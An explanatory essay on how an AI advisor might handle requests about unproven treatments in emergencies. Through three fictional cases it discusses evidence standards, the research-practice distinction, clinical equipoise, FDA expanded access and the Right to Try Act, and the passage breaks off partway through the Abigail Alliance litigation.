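# When an AI Advisor Should Recommend an Unproven Treatment in an Emergency

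## What it means for an AI to recommend an unproven treatment

An unproven treatment is one that no adequate human trial has shown to benefit patients with the condition it is being used for. Doctors have always used some unproven treatments, usually because a patient was dying and they had nothing better to offer, and people in medicine have argued for about fifty years over when doctors should do so. Patients, clinicians and officials now bring the same choice to AI advisors, meaning any AI systems that answer questions about what to do. The three requests that follow are fictional, including the numbers.

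The patient is a 58-year-old woman whose pancreatic cancer has spread and no longer responds to any standard treatment. Her oncologist expects her to live about four months. She has read about a drug that no regulator has approved. Its maker has given it to 30 people in an early safety trial; tumours shrank in three, and two had serious liver damage. She is too ill to qualify for the next trial, which will report in two years. She asks whether she should try to get the drug.

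The clinician's request comes from a doctor on night duty in an outbreak ward, treating a fever that kills about half of the people who catch it. The doctor has nineteen patients and four doses of an antibody that protected most of the infected monkeys in one laboratory study but has never been given to a human. One patient, a 30-year-old man, is getting worse fast, and the doctor asks whether to give him a dose tonight.

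A country is in the fourth week of an epidemic of a new respiratory virus. It has 2,000 known cases, the number doubles every week, and about one infected person in a hundred dies. A cheap pill, used for decades against another disease, stops the virus in cell cultures, and one clinic has reported that all 40 of its patients who took the pill recovered. A randomised trial, which assigns patients to treatments by chance, could give an answer in eight weeks. The country's health ministry asks an AI advisor whether to recommend the pill to everyone infected in the meantime.

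More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a June Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults, in which 34% used chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes and 22% used them to learn about treatments. The survey did not separate unproven treatments from standard ones. *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* (O'Reilly, 2026) reports an American Medical Association survey of nearly 1,700 physicians, in which 81% used AI at work and 39% used it to summarise research and standards of care. Companies have quickly followed with dedicated health products. *Big Tech and the Rise of Consumer-Facing Health AI Assistants* (Athni, 2026) compares five of them, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft,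 Amazon and the Alphabet subsidiary Verily. In November Apple added a study app that answers health questions with linked citations, according to ABC News's *Apple launches an AI health chatbot as part of a research study* (2026).

### Unproven, disproven, off-label, investigational, alternative

A drug's benefit is always for a particular condition, so the ministry's pill is unproven for the new virus even though it is proven for its old disease. Calling a treatment "unproven" means people don't know whether it works, and some unproven treatments do.

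A disproven treatment is one that researchers have tested and found not to work. Lithium, an old psychiatric drug, is an example in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement and usually kills within a few years. Early results were promising. The review *Potential application of lithium in Parkinson's and other neurodegenerative diseases* reports that mice with a form of the disease fell ill later and lived longer on lithium, and that in a 15-month human study, patients on lithium declined more slowly than a comparison group on riluzole, a standard ALS drug. Larger trials did not confirm these benefits. Someone with ALS who asks about lithium today should therefore be told that researchers tested it and found no benefit, not that its effect is still unknown.

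Even that answer holds only for the people tested. *Lithium carbonate in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis patients homozygous for the C-allele* (Willemse, Roes and colleagues, 2022) describes a planned randomised trial in patients with one genetic variant. A drug that fails in a disease overall may still work in a subgroup. This point is easy to abuse, because the promoter of almost any failed treatment can name a subgroup that nobody has tested.

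"Off-label" is a regulatory term for using an approved drug for a disease, at a dose, or in a form that the approval does not cover. The FDA's *Understanding Unapproved Use of Approved Drugs "Off Label"* gives the example of a chemotherapy approved for one cancer that doctors use against another, and warns patients that the FDA, the US drug regulator, has not found the drug safe and effective for the second use. There may still be good evidence for such a use. Medical Xpress (2012) reported that some antidepressants were a first-line treatment for nerve pain although the FDA had not approved them for it. More than half of all cancer drug use is off-label, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Off-Label Use of Prescription Drugs*. An advisor that took "off-label" to mean "unproven" would warn people away from ordinary good care. The ministry's doctors may well be free to prescribe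 the old pill, and the ministry could make the opposite mistake of taking that freedom as evidence that the pill works.

An investigational drug, such as the one the patient requested, is one that researchers are still studying and no regulator has approved. ECRI, a US patient-safety organisation, distinguishes the use of such drugs from off-label prescribing, which it calls common and accepted.

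NCCIH's *Complementary, Alternative, or Integrative Health*, a fact sheet from the US National Institutes of Health, calls a non-mainstream treatment "alternative" when people use it in place of conventional medicine and "complementary" when they use it alongside. Suppose a man with a curable lymphoma takes a herbal mixture instead of chemotherapy. Even if the herbs are harmless, he is giving up a cure. The woman with pancreatic cancer has no cure to give up, so she risks less by trying something equally unproven, though it could still mean considerable side effects, expense and lost time.

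### How evidence builds up

Most drugs begin in the laboratory, where researchers try them on cells or isolated proteins. A dish of cells has no liver to break the drug down, and researchers can use concentrations that would poison a person, so stopping a virus there is weak evidence that a drug will work in a patient. Animal studies come next. They show how a whole body handles the drug, but their results mislead fairly often, as the lithium results in mice did. In the United States, a company must give the FDA its animal and toxicity data before it starts human trials. Case reports, in which doctors describe what happened to one patient or a handful, can appear at any stage.

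Human trials usually run in three phases. In phase 1, researchers give the drug to a few dozen people, mainly to find a safe dose. The 30 people in the patient's request were in a phase 1 trial. In phase 2, researchers give the drug to more patients, up to a few hundred, and look for early signs that it works. In phase 3, they compare it with a standard treatment or a placebo (a dummy treatment) in a group large enough to show a difference. The Emory Hope Clinic's *About Clinical Trials* puts the typical size of a phase 3 trial in the thousands, though trials in rare diseases are far smaller.

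The clinic's 40 recoveries are close to worthless as evidence, though they may sound more convincing than a cell culture. If 99 in 100 infected people survive anyway, the probability that 40 untreated patients all survive is 0.99 to the power of 40, or about 67%, so about two in three clinics that gave 40 patients sugar pills would report the same perfect record. This calculation favors the clinic, because it assumes that its patients were as sick as everyone else and that nobody got worse, went to a hospital and dropped out of the count.

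The three shrunken tumours are a little more informative. Advanced pancreatic tumours hardly ever shrink by themselves, so the drug probably caused the shrinkage. But shrinking a tumour doesn't always prolong life, and without a comparison group nobody can tell whether those three patients lived longer than they would have without the drug.

A randomised trial provides the comparison. In *Lithium in patients with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (LiCALS)* (2013), investigators at ten British centres randomly assigned patients already taking riluzole, with equal odds, to lithium or matching placebo tablets for 18 months. Random assignment should have made the two groups alike on average in age, severity and everything else, including things nobody had thought to measure. Neither the patients nor the staff who assessed them knew who was taking lithium, so hope could not bias the assessments. The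 investigators chose their main measure, survival at 18 months, in advance. They also analysed all patients in their assigned groups, whether or not they kept taking the tablets. The sickest patients are often the first to stop, so leaving out those who stopped could have made lithium look better than it was. The investigators found no evidence that lithium lengthened life.

None of the three treatments has come this far. The antibody has passed an animal study, and the cancer drug has passed a phase 1 trial. The pill's long safety record in its old use counts in its favor, but the only evidence for using it against the new virus is a cell culture study and an anecdote.

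### Describing, recommending, helping and declining

The woman with pancreatic cancer has asked whether she should try to get the drug. An advisor could describe the drug or recommend it, which means telling her that she should take it. It could also help her get it, for example by drafting a letter to the company, or decline to discuss it. A reason for one of these responses often doesn't support another, though people tend to treat them as one when they ask whether an AI "should give advice about unproven drugs".

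A description of a drug must be accurate and complete, including the bad results, but it can be justified by very weak evidence because it doesn't require that the drug work. An account that mentioned the three tumours that shrank but omitted the two cases of liver damage would in effect be a recommendation, even if every sentence in it were true.

Before recommending the drug, the advisor would have to compare it with the alternative, which is about four months to live with care aimed at her comfort. It would have to weigh a small chance of a benefit of unknown size against a risk of liver damage that might spoil some of the time she has left. It would also have to know what she wants from that time, which no trial report contains. Telling her not to take the drug is also a recommendation and needs the same justification. Advice to the ministry needs a stronger justification, because officials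 who accept it will pass it on to thousands of people whose circumstances differ.

An advisor can help someone get a treatment without recommending it. It might think the drug a poor bet and still help her write the letter, because the choice is hers and the route is lawful. Human professionals often do this. But help makes acting easier, and an advisor that offers a finished letter before she has decided pushes her towards sending it. Some products already help users act. Amazon's assistant, as Athni describes it, lets users book appointments and arrange medication renewals. In November 2026, OpenAI added agents that operate healthcare software to its product for healthcare organisations (*More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare*).

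Declining may protect the advisor from blame, but the patient still has four months to live and still knows the name of the drug. She may ask her oncologist, which would be good, or she may ask someone who sells it. KFF, a US health policy research organisation, found that 58% of adults who had used AI for physical health advice in the past year later followed up with a doctor or other provider. For the other four in ten or so, the AI system's answer, or its refusal to give one, may have been the last professional-sounding advice they got. HealthDay (2026) reported on a West Health-Gallup survey from late 2025 in which 27% of recent users of AI for health information did not want to pay for a doctor's visit and 14% were unable to. An advisor can still have good reason to decline, for example if someone asks how to brew an injectable drug at home. But the reason must show that this person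 is better off without an answer, and the fact that a treatment is unproven does not show that.

### When uncertainty is urgent

Urgent uncertainty, as used here, requires a real deadline, after which the option is gone or the harm it might have prevented has already happened. It also requires that the evidence needed to settle the question cannot arrive before that deadline. Feeling that time is short is not enough, because almost everyone who asks about an unproven treatment feels that way.

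The patient's request meets both conditions, because the patient has four months to live and the next trial won't report for two years. The clinician's request also meets them, because the clinician must decide by morning. The ministry's request meets them only partly. If cases kept doubling every week, the country would have about 512,000 by the time the trial reported, and about 5,000 deaths at a rate of one in a hundred. The evidence will come too late for those people but in time for everyone infected afterwards, so the ministry faces an urgent decision about the next eight weeks and an ordinary one about the rest of the epidemic.

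Suppose a man has just learned that he has a small, slow-growing prostate cancer, and a private clinic abroad offers him an unproven treatment at a reduced price if he pays by Friday. The clinic set that deadline for commercial reasons. His cancer will be much the same in a month, which gives him time to get a second opinion and a proper account of the standard options. In other cases the deadline is real, but better evidence will arrive before it. If a patient must choose a drug within two weeks, and a genetic test that will show whether it can act on her tumour comes back in five days, she should wait for the test. Before taking any view of the treatment, an advisor can do a lot of good just by checking whether the deadline is real and whether better evidence will arrive in time.

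That check does not help the woman with pancreatic cancer, because for her, waiting for proof means never taking the drug. Her request raises questions of caution, disclosure and deference. The question of caution is how much evidence the advisor should require before it recommends a treatment, and whether a short deadline should lower that requirement. The question of disclosure is what it must tell her, including how often systems like it are wrong. The question of deference is whose judgment should prevail when she, her oncologist, the regulator and the advisor, based on its own reading of the evidence, disagree. Doctors were arguing over versions of all three long before AI advisors existed, and much of that argument began with the line between treating a patient and doing research on one.

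## Medical practice, innovation and research

In 1973 Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings on human experimentation. The psychiatrist Jay Katz testified that doctors were increasingly labelling their studies as therapy, because the guidelines on research did not cover therapy. The Tuskegee study had recently become a public scandal. Its researchers had watched syphilis run its course in poor black men, and had kept effective treatment from them long after other patients could get it. In 1974 Congress created a National Commission to protect the subjects of research. One of the commission's tasks was to consider the "boundaries" between research and accepted medical practice. *The historical foundations of the research-practice distinction in bioethics* (Beauchamp and Saghai, 2012) traces this task to Katz's testimony.

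### The Belmont definitions

The National Commission's 1979 *Belmont Report* distinguishes medical practice from research, and US regulations still follow that distinction. Practice means diagnosis, prevention or treatment that aims "solely to enhance the well-being of an individual patient" and has "a reasonable expectation of success". Research means an activity designed to test a hypothesis and so contribute to "generalizable knowledge", usually under a written protocol.

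Medical practice and research differ mainly in purpose, and the definition of research doesn't depend on whether a treatment is new or dangerous. A doctor who changes a woman's blood-pressure pill and checks her pressure a week later learns something, but only about her. If the doctor gives two different pills to 200 patients under a written plan to find out which works better, that is research, even if both pills are decades old and every patient does well.

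The line between practice and research determines who must review a plan before anyone carries it out. Researchers must submit a study to an institutional review board, a committee that checks whether the risks are acceptable and whether participants will know they are in a study and be free to refuse. The doctor and patient decide on ordinary treatment without such a committee, and outside checks such as malpractice suits mostly come after something has gone wrong. Under the National Commission's rule, if an activity combines treatment and research, "any element of research" brings the whole activity before the board.

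Some treatments are also meant to help other people. A vaccine protects the person who gets it and everyone that person might have infected. The commission still classed vaccination as practice, because its purpose is not to test a hypothesis. By that reasoning, the health ministry that wants to recommend an old pill to everyone infected would not be doing research, even if a million people took it. The recommendation would look like practice, although the ministry would have little basis for expecting the pill to work and no plan to find out whether it did.

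### Innovative practice

The antibody in the outbreak ward fits neither definition well. The doctor wants to save one man, which is the purpose of practice, but a single monkey study is a weak basis for a "reasonable expectation of success". For such cases, the commission wrote that a significant departure from standard treatment "does not, in and of itself, constitute research", even when the treatment is new and untested. People now call this innovative practice. The commission added that "radically new procedures" should become the object of formal research at an early stage, and it made hospital committees responsible for insisting on this. It did not say how early, or what should happen if no committee insisted.

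The commissioners knew what they were leaving out. Beauchamp and Saghai found from the transcripts and drafts that untested treatments in everyday care had alarmed the commissioners. Stephen Toulmin, a philosopher on the staff, suspected that Congress had wrongly assumed research to be more hazardous than normal practice. An early draft required professional committees to appraise poorly tested techniques systematically, but the commission cut that passage from the final report. It held back because Congress had asked it to protect research subjects, not patients in general, and because organised medicine would have fought any attempt to regulate practice. Robert Cooke, one of the commissioners, said the commission "never would have been born" if Congress had given it power over medical practice.

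When an advisor tells a doctor that no review board has to approve a single untested dose, it is describing the limits of the boards' jurisdiction, which politicians and doctors settled in the 1970s. The doctor shouldn't take this as a sign that anyone has judged the dose safe.

The category is still useful. *The Belmont Report and Innovative Practice* (2020) treats it as one of the commission's less well-known achievements, because people so often mistake new treatment for research. It also finds the passage "somewhat cryptic" and limited. If every new treatment counted as research, a surgeon who had to improvise during an operation would need a committee's approval first, and calling the operation research would not ensure that anyone learned from it.

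Earl warns in *Innovative Practice, Clinical Research, and the Ethical Advancement of Medicine* that innovative practice can let useless or harmful treatments spread through medicine without rigorous evaluation, which puts many more people at risk than the first patient. Earl starts with a case from January 2016. Valerie Hobbs, aged 53, was dying of severe sepsis, a runaway response to infection, and standard treatment had failed. Her doctor, Paul Marik, gave her large intravenous doses of vitamin C with a steroid and thiamine, a combination that nobody had tried in humans. She recovered, as did the next two patients he treated. It is hard to blame Marik for the first dose, but three recoveries can persuade a lot of doctors, and later randomised trials did not confirm the benefit.

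In a worse case, doctors in the 1990s began treating advanced breast cancer with very high doses of chemotherapy followed by a bone marrow transplant. *Varieties of Community Uncertainty and Clinical Equipoise* (London, Kane and Kimmelman, 2023) points out that doctors and patients were easily persuaded to try something more aggressive because the standard treatment was poor. About 40,000 women had the treatment, while only about 1,000 joined the trial of it. The trial found that it was no better than standard therapy and caused considerable harm. If more of those women had joined the trial, doctors could have learned this sooner and spared many of the others.

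### The Declaration of Helsinki

Paragraph 37 of the World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, an international code of ethics for medical research, covers unproven interventions. Under the 2013 version, a doctor whose patient had no proven option left "may use an unproven intervention" if the doctor judged that it offered hope of saving life, restoring health or relieving suffering. The doctor had to seek expert advice and get consent first, and the treatment was supposed to be studied in research afterwards.

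During the COVID-19 pandemic, some people claimed that the words "may use" created a right, and so defended drugs that trials had already shown to be ineffective. In 2024 the association rewrote the paragraph, removing those words and the condition that the treatment offer hope in the doctor's judgement. The new text covers patients for whom approved options are inadequate or ineffective and who cannot enrol in a trial. Doctors must first take expert advice, weigh the risks, burdens and benefits, and get informed consent. They must also record and share data when appropriate, "avoid compromising clinical trials", and never use such treatment to get around the protections for research participants. The text still calls for later research on the treatment.

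The condition about trials changes the most. The woman with pancreatic cancer meets it because she is too ill for the next trial, but a healthier patient who qualified for that trial and preferred to be certain of getting the drug would not. Both versions of the paragraph apply only to "an individual patient", so neither supports a ministry's recommendation for a whole country. A ministry that told everyone infected to take the pill would also make a trial harder to run, since few people will agree to let chance decide whether they get a drug their government has just recommended.

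### Is the line in the right place?

Some bioethicists think the commission's line now does more harm than good. Lantos (2020), in *The Belmont Report and Innovative Clinical Research*, points out that the typical American doctor works for a corporation or health system, which uses data to measure quality, encourage efficiency and standardise care. He argues that an employed doctor's loyalty to the system and its metrics competes with loyalty to the patient, much as a researcher's loyalty to science does. He proposes a single system of oversight for all these activities.

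In 2013, Nancy Kass, Ruth Faden and several colleagues, including Beauchamp, had made a broader case against the distinction between research and treatment. They argued that in a "learning health system", which continually studies its own routine care to improve it, nobody can say where treatment stops and the search for general knowledge begins. Childhood cancer care has worked like this for decades, because most of the children are treated under research protocols. They also denied that research is more dangerous than treatment. Many standard treatments have never been properly tested, and several reviews have found that patients in trials do no worse than patients outside them. The Hastings Center's *Experts Propose Overhaul of Ethics Oversight of Research* (2013) quotes their conclusion that the distinction leaves many patients either "underprotected from clinical practice risks" or "overprotected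 from learning activities that are of low risk".

*Fit for Purpose* (Morain, Kass and Faden, 2025) reports that fewer than 10% of current recommendations in cardiology rest on the highest-quality evidence and over 40% rest on expert opinion alone, even though cardiology is one of the better-studied parts of medicine.

Treatments designed for one person are also hard to classify as either medical practice or research. An antisense drug, a short strand of synthetic genetic material, can target a mutation known in only one patient, so there may never be a group of patients for a trial. *Preparing n-of-1 Antisense Oligonucleotide Treatments for Rare Neurological Diseases in Europe* argues for collecting and analysing data alongside the care of such patients, even when the main purpose is to help them.

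Brody and Miller (2013), in *The Research-Clinical Practice Distinction, Learning Health Systems, and Relationships*, share the critics' wish for lighter regulation of learning health systems. But they want to keep the distinction between research and practice, because an investigator's relationship with a participant differs from a doctor's with a patient. Miller and Rosenstein had made this point earlier, in a passage that Morain and colleagues quote. In medical care, the patient and the doctor both want the patient to get well. In a trial, the patient usually still wants that, but the investigator mainly wants to answer a question about a group. An investigator may need a participant to stay on the assigned treatment, or to have a biopsy that will not change her care. A patient who thinks of the investigator simply as her doctor will misunderstand the reasons for some of this.

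The critics are right about risk, but the defenders are right about loyalty. If employed doctors have divided loyalties too, as Lantos argues, that justifies closer oversight of practice but not looser oversight of research. The two camps also disagree less than they seem to about urgent unproven treatments. Morain and colleagues now want oversight to depend on how much risk a study adds and whether it takes away a choice that patients would have cared about. They would ease the rules for comparing treatments already in wide use, but they think strict review suits studies of experimental products with high uncertainty, which would include the antibody. The critics do identify a problem with giving a single dose outside a study, where the patient faces the same uncertainty but no committee reviews the decision.

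### Clinical equipoise

A doctor who wants to run a randomised trial has to let chance decide who gets the treatment, which seems to conflict with the duty to give each patient the best care available. According to *Rehabilitating equipoise* (2003), the legal scholar Charles Fried's answer was that a doctor may offer a patient a place in such a trial only when genuinely uncertain which treatment is better. This uncertainty is called equipoise.

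Freedman (1987), in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, argued that hardly any trial could meet this standard if it required an exact balance of evidence. Researchers usually propose a trial because a new treatment looks promising, so the evidence already favours one treatment before the first patient enrols. Even if it doesn't, the first few results may tip the balance. Freedman called this exact balance "theoretical equipoise" and proposed a different standard, clinical equipoise, which exists when informed experts honestly disagree, or soon would, about which treatment is better. A trial is then ethical if the disagreement exists at the start and the trial has a reasonable prospect of settling it.

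London and colleagues score each expert from 0 to 100% on confidence that the new treatment is better than the standard one. Under Fried's standard, the doctor running the trial must be about 50% confident. Under Freedman's, the doctor can be 80% confident, provided that one "reasonable minority" of informed experts is below 50% and another is above it. Every patient in the trial then gets a treatment that a reasonable minority of experts would have chosen for her anyway.

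Freedman defends the doctor at 80% on the grounds that medicine is a shared body of knowledge, and a hunch that has not convinced competent colleagues has no special authority over a patient's care. It is largely luck that the patient is seeing this doctor and not an equally good one with the opposite view. Freedman thought that a doctor with a decided preference, based on more than a hunch, might still have a duty to tell the patient about it and to say that other experts disagree. The patient can refuse to join the trial if she would rather trust her own doctor's judgment.

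People will disagree about what counts as a "reasonable minority" when a treatment has a few determined supporters. Extreme cases are clearer. Freedman used the example of Laetrile, a discredited cancer remedy with no support among experts, and concluded that a trial of it would be unethical. An AI advisor can also use the standard when someone asks whether a trial is fair to patients. The advisor has to find out whether informed experts disagree, and why, because its own estimate that a drug probably works is no more decisive than one doctor's preference.

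### One dose, forty doses, and a coin toss

Suppose the doctor in the outbreak ward gives the antibody tonight to the 30-year-old man who is getting worse. This is innovative practice, because the doctor is trying to save him and has no hypothesis or protocol. Writing up the case afterwards would not change that. Bioethics Today's *"Innovative Treatment" vs Research* quotes a 1993 handbook for review boards under which the distinction depends on the doctor's intent before treatment. If the doctor already plans to collect more data than care requires, in order to publish them, the single case is research.

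The doctor might later receive more doses and treat forty patients, keeping records on all of them. If these are ordinary ward charts, the treatment is still innovative practice, but someone should have insisted on a formal study well before the fortieth patient. If the doctor decided in advance to measure the same things in every patient on the same days, to find out whether the antibody works, it is research and needs a board's review. The patients might not notice any difference. The World Health Organization has a framework for roughly this kind of monitored use, and people still disagree about whether it is really research.

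The records would also lack a comparison group, as do the clinic's 40 recoveries on the old pill. Even if 28 of the 40 patients in the records survived, when the doctor expected about 20 to, the doctor might have chosen stronger patients, or the nursing might have improved since the outbreak began.

In the last version, the doctor randomly assigns twenty of the forty patients to the antibody and the other twenty to the ward's usual care, then compares the deaths. This is research by any definition, so it needs prior review and clinical equipoise. Equipoise is plausible here, since some experts would be impressed by the monkey results and others would worry about a first use in very sick humans. Freedman's second condition, that the trial can be expected to settle the disagreement, is harder to meet. If ten patients died on usual care and four on the antibody, a gap at least that large would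 still occur about one time in ten if the antibody did nothing. Forty patients might therefore leave the experts as divided as before, and the doctor would do better to run the trial jointly with other wards.

Assigning a treatment by chance does not by itself make its use research. A doctor with nineteen patients and four doses of an antibody could draw lots because that is a fair way to share them. The draw becomes part of a study only if the doctor plans to compare the patients who receive the antibody with those who don't. But scarcity makes a trial easier to defend, because fifteen patients will go without the antibody however the doctor chooses.

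The advisor can use these distinctions tonight, whether or not its own advice counts as practice. It should suggest a second expert opinion, consent from the patient or someone who can speak for him, and notes good enough for other doctors to learn from. It should not send the doctor to a research review board over a single dose meant to save one man, who may die before a board could meet. It should also ask what the doctor plans to do with the other three doses and any later ones, and raise the possibility of a trial before the antibody becomes routine. No regulator has approved the antibody, so the doctor may still need permission to use it under drug regulators' own rules.

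## The rules for access to unapproved drugs

The woman with pancreatic cancer can't simply buy the drug she has read about. US companies file the data they need for human trials in an investigational new drug application (IND), and most people who take unapproved drugs take them in those trials. Expanded access, often called compassionate use, is a set of FDA rules that lets a patient who can't join a trial take the drug as treatment. According to FDA's *Expanded Access to Investigational Drugs for Treatment Use* (2009), the agency allowed this informally until 1987, when it first wrote treatment use into its regulations. The present rules date from 2009 and created categories for individual patients, intermediate-size groups, and widespread use, according to *Let It Grow*, a note from the law firm AGG.

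### Applying for one patient

The conditions are in part 312, subpart I, of the federal drug regulations, available online in the eCFR. The patient must have a serious or immediately life-threatening disease and no comparable or satisfactory alternative. A disease is immediately life-threatening if death is reasonably likely "within a matter of months", so a woman with about four months to live qualifies. The potential benefit must justify the potential risks, and those risks must not be unreasonable for someone with her disease. Two cases of serious liver damage in 30 people would rule out a headache pill, but probably not this drug. Treating her must also not interfere with trials that could lead to the drug's approval. She is too ill for the next trial, so treating her won't deprive it of a participant, though it could use up doses the trial needs if the company has made only a small batch.

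The patient can't apply for access herself. Her oncologist or the company has to do it, and the oncologist must first judge that the drug probably poses no greater risk to her than the cancer does. Even when the cancer is about to kill her, the drug could be the greater risk. If the cancer has spread to her liver and the liver is already failing, a drug that damages livers could kill her within days.

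The company decides whether to supply the drug. If it agrees, it usually also grants the oncologist a right of reference, which lets the FDA consult the data in the company's existing IND when reviewing the oncologist's request. Without that right, the oncologist would have to submit the drug's chemistry, manufacturing and toxicology data, which hardly any oncologist has. The oncologist adds the patient's history, the standard options and why they are unsuitable, the dose, the length of treatment, and the tests that will be used to monitor her.

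An ethics board must also review the plan. Columbia University's *Expanded Access of Investigational Products* explains that a doctor can avoid a meeting of the full board by ticking a box on the FDA's short form for single patients. The board's chair, or another member the board has designated, can then agree to the treatment. Under the regulation, the oncologist is an investigator and must obtain informed consent, keep records and report adverse events. The treatment is still medical practice by the *Belmont Report*'s definitions, because the aim is to help one woman, but the FDA requires many of the protections used in research.

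The FDA then decides whether the case meets the conditions and whether the patient could get the drug through another existing study or access programme. Treatment may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application, or sooner if the agency agrees. Permission usually covers a single course of treatment, and afterwards the doctor or the company must send the FDA a written summary of the results.

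If the patient can't wait for paperwork, the doctor can telephone the FDA, which has an emergency number for nights and weekends, and an official can give permission during the call. The doctor must explain how the case meets the usual conditions and send the written application within 15 working days. Under the FDA's rules for ethics boards, a doctor who has no time to consult the board may treat first but must report to it within five working days.

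A doctor in an American outbreak ward could use this procedure for the antibody tonight. A drug that no one has taken before can qualify for expanded access, but only if there is enough toxicology data to conclude that the dose is reasonably safe. The FDA ordinarily wants about as much data as it would before a trial of the same size. A monkey study that tested only whether the antibody protects against the fever may not provide this, so the doctor would need to reach someone at the manufacturer as well as the FDA. In another country, the national regulator's rules would apply, and the World Health Organization has its own framework, MEURI, for this kind of emergency use.

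The FDA requires more evidence as the number of patients grows. For an intermediate-size group, it must find enough evidence of safety to justify a trial in about as many people, plus at least preliminary evidence that the drug works or could plausibly work. For widespread use, the drug must be in a controlled trial or have completed all its trials, and the company must be actively seeking approval. If the disease is serious but not immediately life-threatening, the FDA ordinarily expects phase 3 results or compelling phase 2 results.

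These rules are a useful guide to how much evidence the ministry should want, even though they wouldn't govern its pill, which regulators have already approved for another disease. A cell culture study and 40 recoveries would fall far short of the standard for widespread use.

### What a 99% approval rate means

FDA's *Expanded Access (Compassionate Use) Submission Data* shows that the agency allowed 2,261 of the 2,288 new single-patient INDs in fiscal 2023, or about 99%. It allowed all 770 of the emergency requests. From fiscal 2019 to 2023, it allowed 17,806 of 17,964 single-patient requests, more than half of which came in fiscal 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic began. Over the same five years, it allowed a smaller share of new INDs for larger groups, 102 of 117 for intermediate-size groups and 30 of 37 for widespread use.

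The 99% figure is the share of requests the FDA allows, and the FDA sees a request only after a doctor has agreed to make it and, in nearly every case, a company has agreed to supply the drug. A patient could easily mistake the figure for the chance of getting the drug, or even the chance that the drug will help. Suppose that 1,000 patients ask about a drug, their doctors talk 300 of them out of it, and the company turns down another 500. If the FDA allows 198 of the remaining 200 requests, its approval rate is 99%, but fewer than one in five of the patients who asked get the drug. These numbers are invented, but companies do refuse more often than the FDA. Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, told the fact-checking organisation FactCheck.org in *No Evidence for Trump’s Right to Try Claim* (2026) that companies are more likely to say no "by far".

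The FDA's permission also doesn't mean that the drug works. The agency asks whether a possible benefit justifies the risk for someone with no good alternative, and a drug can pass that test and later fail in every trial. The published figures also don't cover what happened to the patients afterwards. Even if the FDA published every doctor's summary, the summaries would have no comparison group, and patients who live long enough to get a drug through this process are probably healthier than those who die while waiting. An AI advisor that quotes the 99% should therefore say what it measures and never offer it as evidence about the drug.

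### The Right to Try Act

In May 2018 President Trump signed the federal Right to Try Act, which created a second route. The patient must have a life-threatening disease, have exhausted the approved treatments and be unable to join a trial of the drug. The Congressional Research Service's *Expanded Access and Right to Try* lists the requirements for the drug. It must have completed a phase 1 trial, and the FDA must not have approved it for any use or halted its testing. Its maker must still be developing it, with either an application for approval pending or a trial under way to show effectiveness. The antibody would not qualify because it has not completed a phase 1 trial. The cancer drug would probably qualify if its next trial has begun and is designed to show whether the drug works.

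The Right to Try Act removes the need for FDA permission and ethics board review, leaving the decision to the patient, the doctor and the company. Pink Sheet's *Passive Adverse Event Approach Is Key Facet Of US FDA's Right-To-Try Rule* reports that the FDA's proposed rules did not require companies to look actively for serious side effects, and that the agency said it would not help anyone work out whether a drug qualified.

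Few people seem to use the Right to Try Act. FDA's *Right to Try Annual Reporting Summary* lists 12 drugs from May 2018 to the end of 2022, four for 2023 and five for 2024. The FDA counts drugs, not patients, so nobody outside the companies can say exactly how many people have taken them. FactCheck.org found no evidence for President Trump's claim that the law has saved thousands of lives, and the Goldwater Institute, which campaigned for the law, said it could not track how many patients had used it. The FDA did not use patients' results from any of the 21 entries when reviewing an application for approval. The Act restricts such use, partly so that companies need not fear that one very sick patient's death will count against their drug. As a result, the Act has added little to what is known about these drugs.

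Right to Try removed the need for FDA review, which rarely stopped anyone. Lurie testified that in fiscal 2010 to 2015 the FDA took a median of four days to review non-emergency requests and usually granted emergency ones immediately by phone. Alison Bateman-House, who studies access to unapproved drugs at New York University, points out that the FDA can use confidential results from trials and other patients to make a company change the treatment plan before the agency approves a request. Supporters of the law could argue that a 99% approval rate makes the four-day review a waste of time, but that rate would also count requests approved only after a change, such as a lower dose for a woman with a weak liver.

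Large companies have mostly kept to expanded access, and Pfizer and Johnson & Johnson have said publicly that they support FDA oversight. A company that needs the FDA's approval to sell its drug has little reason to go around the agency. In a survey of 238 community oncologists cited by FactCheck.org, 46% had tried to use expanded access and 14% had tried to use Right to Try. Jeffrey Singer of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, supported the Right to Try law in 2018 but now says it failed, and in *Patients Have a Right To Try. Why Can’t They Use It?* he calls its record "far thinner than the rhetoric". Singer and Bateman-House both credit the campaign for the law with teaching more people that expanded access existed. Singer also credits it with pushing the FDA to simplify its form, which now takes about 45 minutes to fill in.

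Neither route requires a company to supply the drug. A company may refuse because it has too few doses, or too few staff to handle individual requests. An advisor should tell the woman this early, because she could otherwise spend several of her remaining weeks preparing an application that depends on a company with a policy of refusing.

Since 2021, France has had an early access scheme for serious, rare or disabling diseases when no suitable treatment exists and treatment can't wait. Trial results must already support a strong presumption that the drug is effective and safe. The company applies and must commit to seeking full approval. Public health insurance pays, and doctors must collect data on how their patients do. A trial in which tumours shrank in three of 30 people would probably not be strong enough evidence, so a French oncologist would more likely use a separate compassionate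 route for named patients. France can't force a company to start such a programme either, but a patient who gets in doesn't have to pay for the drug, and other patients may learn something from her treatment.

### Do dying patients have a right to unapproved drugs?

Abigail Burroughs, a 21-year-old student with head and neck cancer, died in 2001 after failing to get cetuximab, an experimental drug that her oncologist thought might help. The FDA approved the drug for her type of cancer in 2006. Her father founded the Abigail Alliance, which sued the FDA in *Abigail Alliance v. von Eschenbach*.

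The alliance argued that people have a fundamental right to try to save their own lives. It based this right on old legal doctrines that let people use force in self-defence, break other laws out of necessity, and receive a rescuer's help without interference. It then argued that an experimental drug may be the only way for a terminally ill patient with no approved treatment left to exercise that right. The drugs in question had passed phase 1, so the FDA already considered them safe enough to give to many more people in trials. The government may override a fundamental right only for a compelling reason and by narrow means, and the alliance argued that a general ban on sales to dying patients was not narrow. It concluded that the FDA could not stop a company from selling these drugs to such patients if both were willing.

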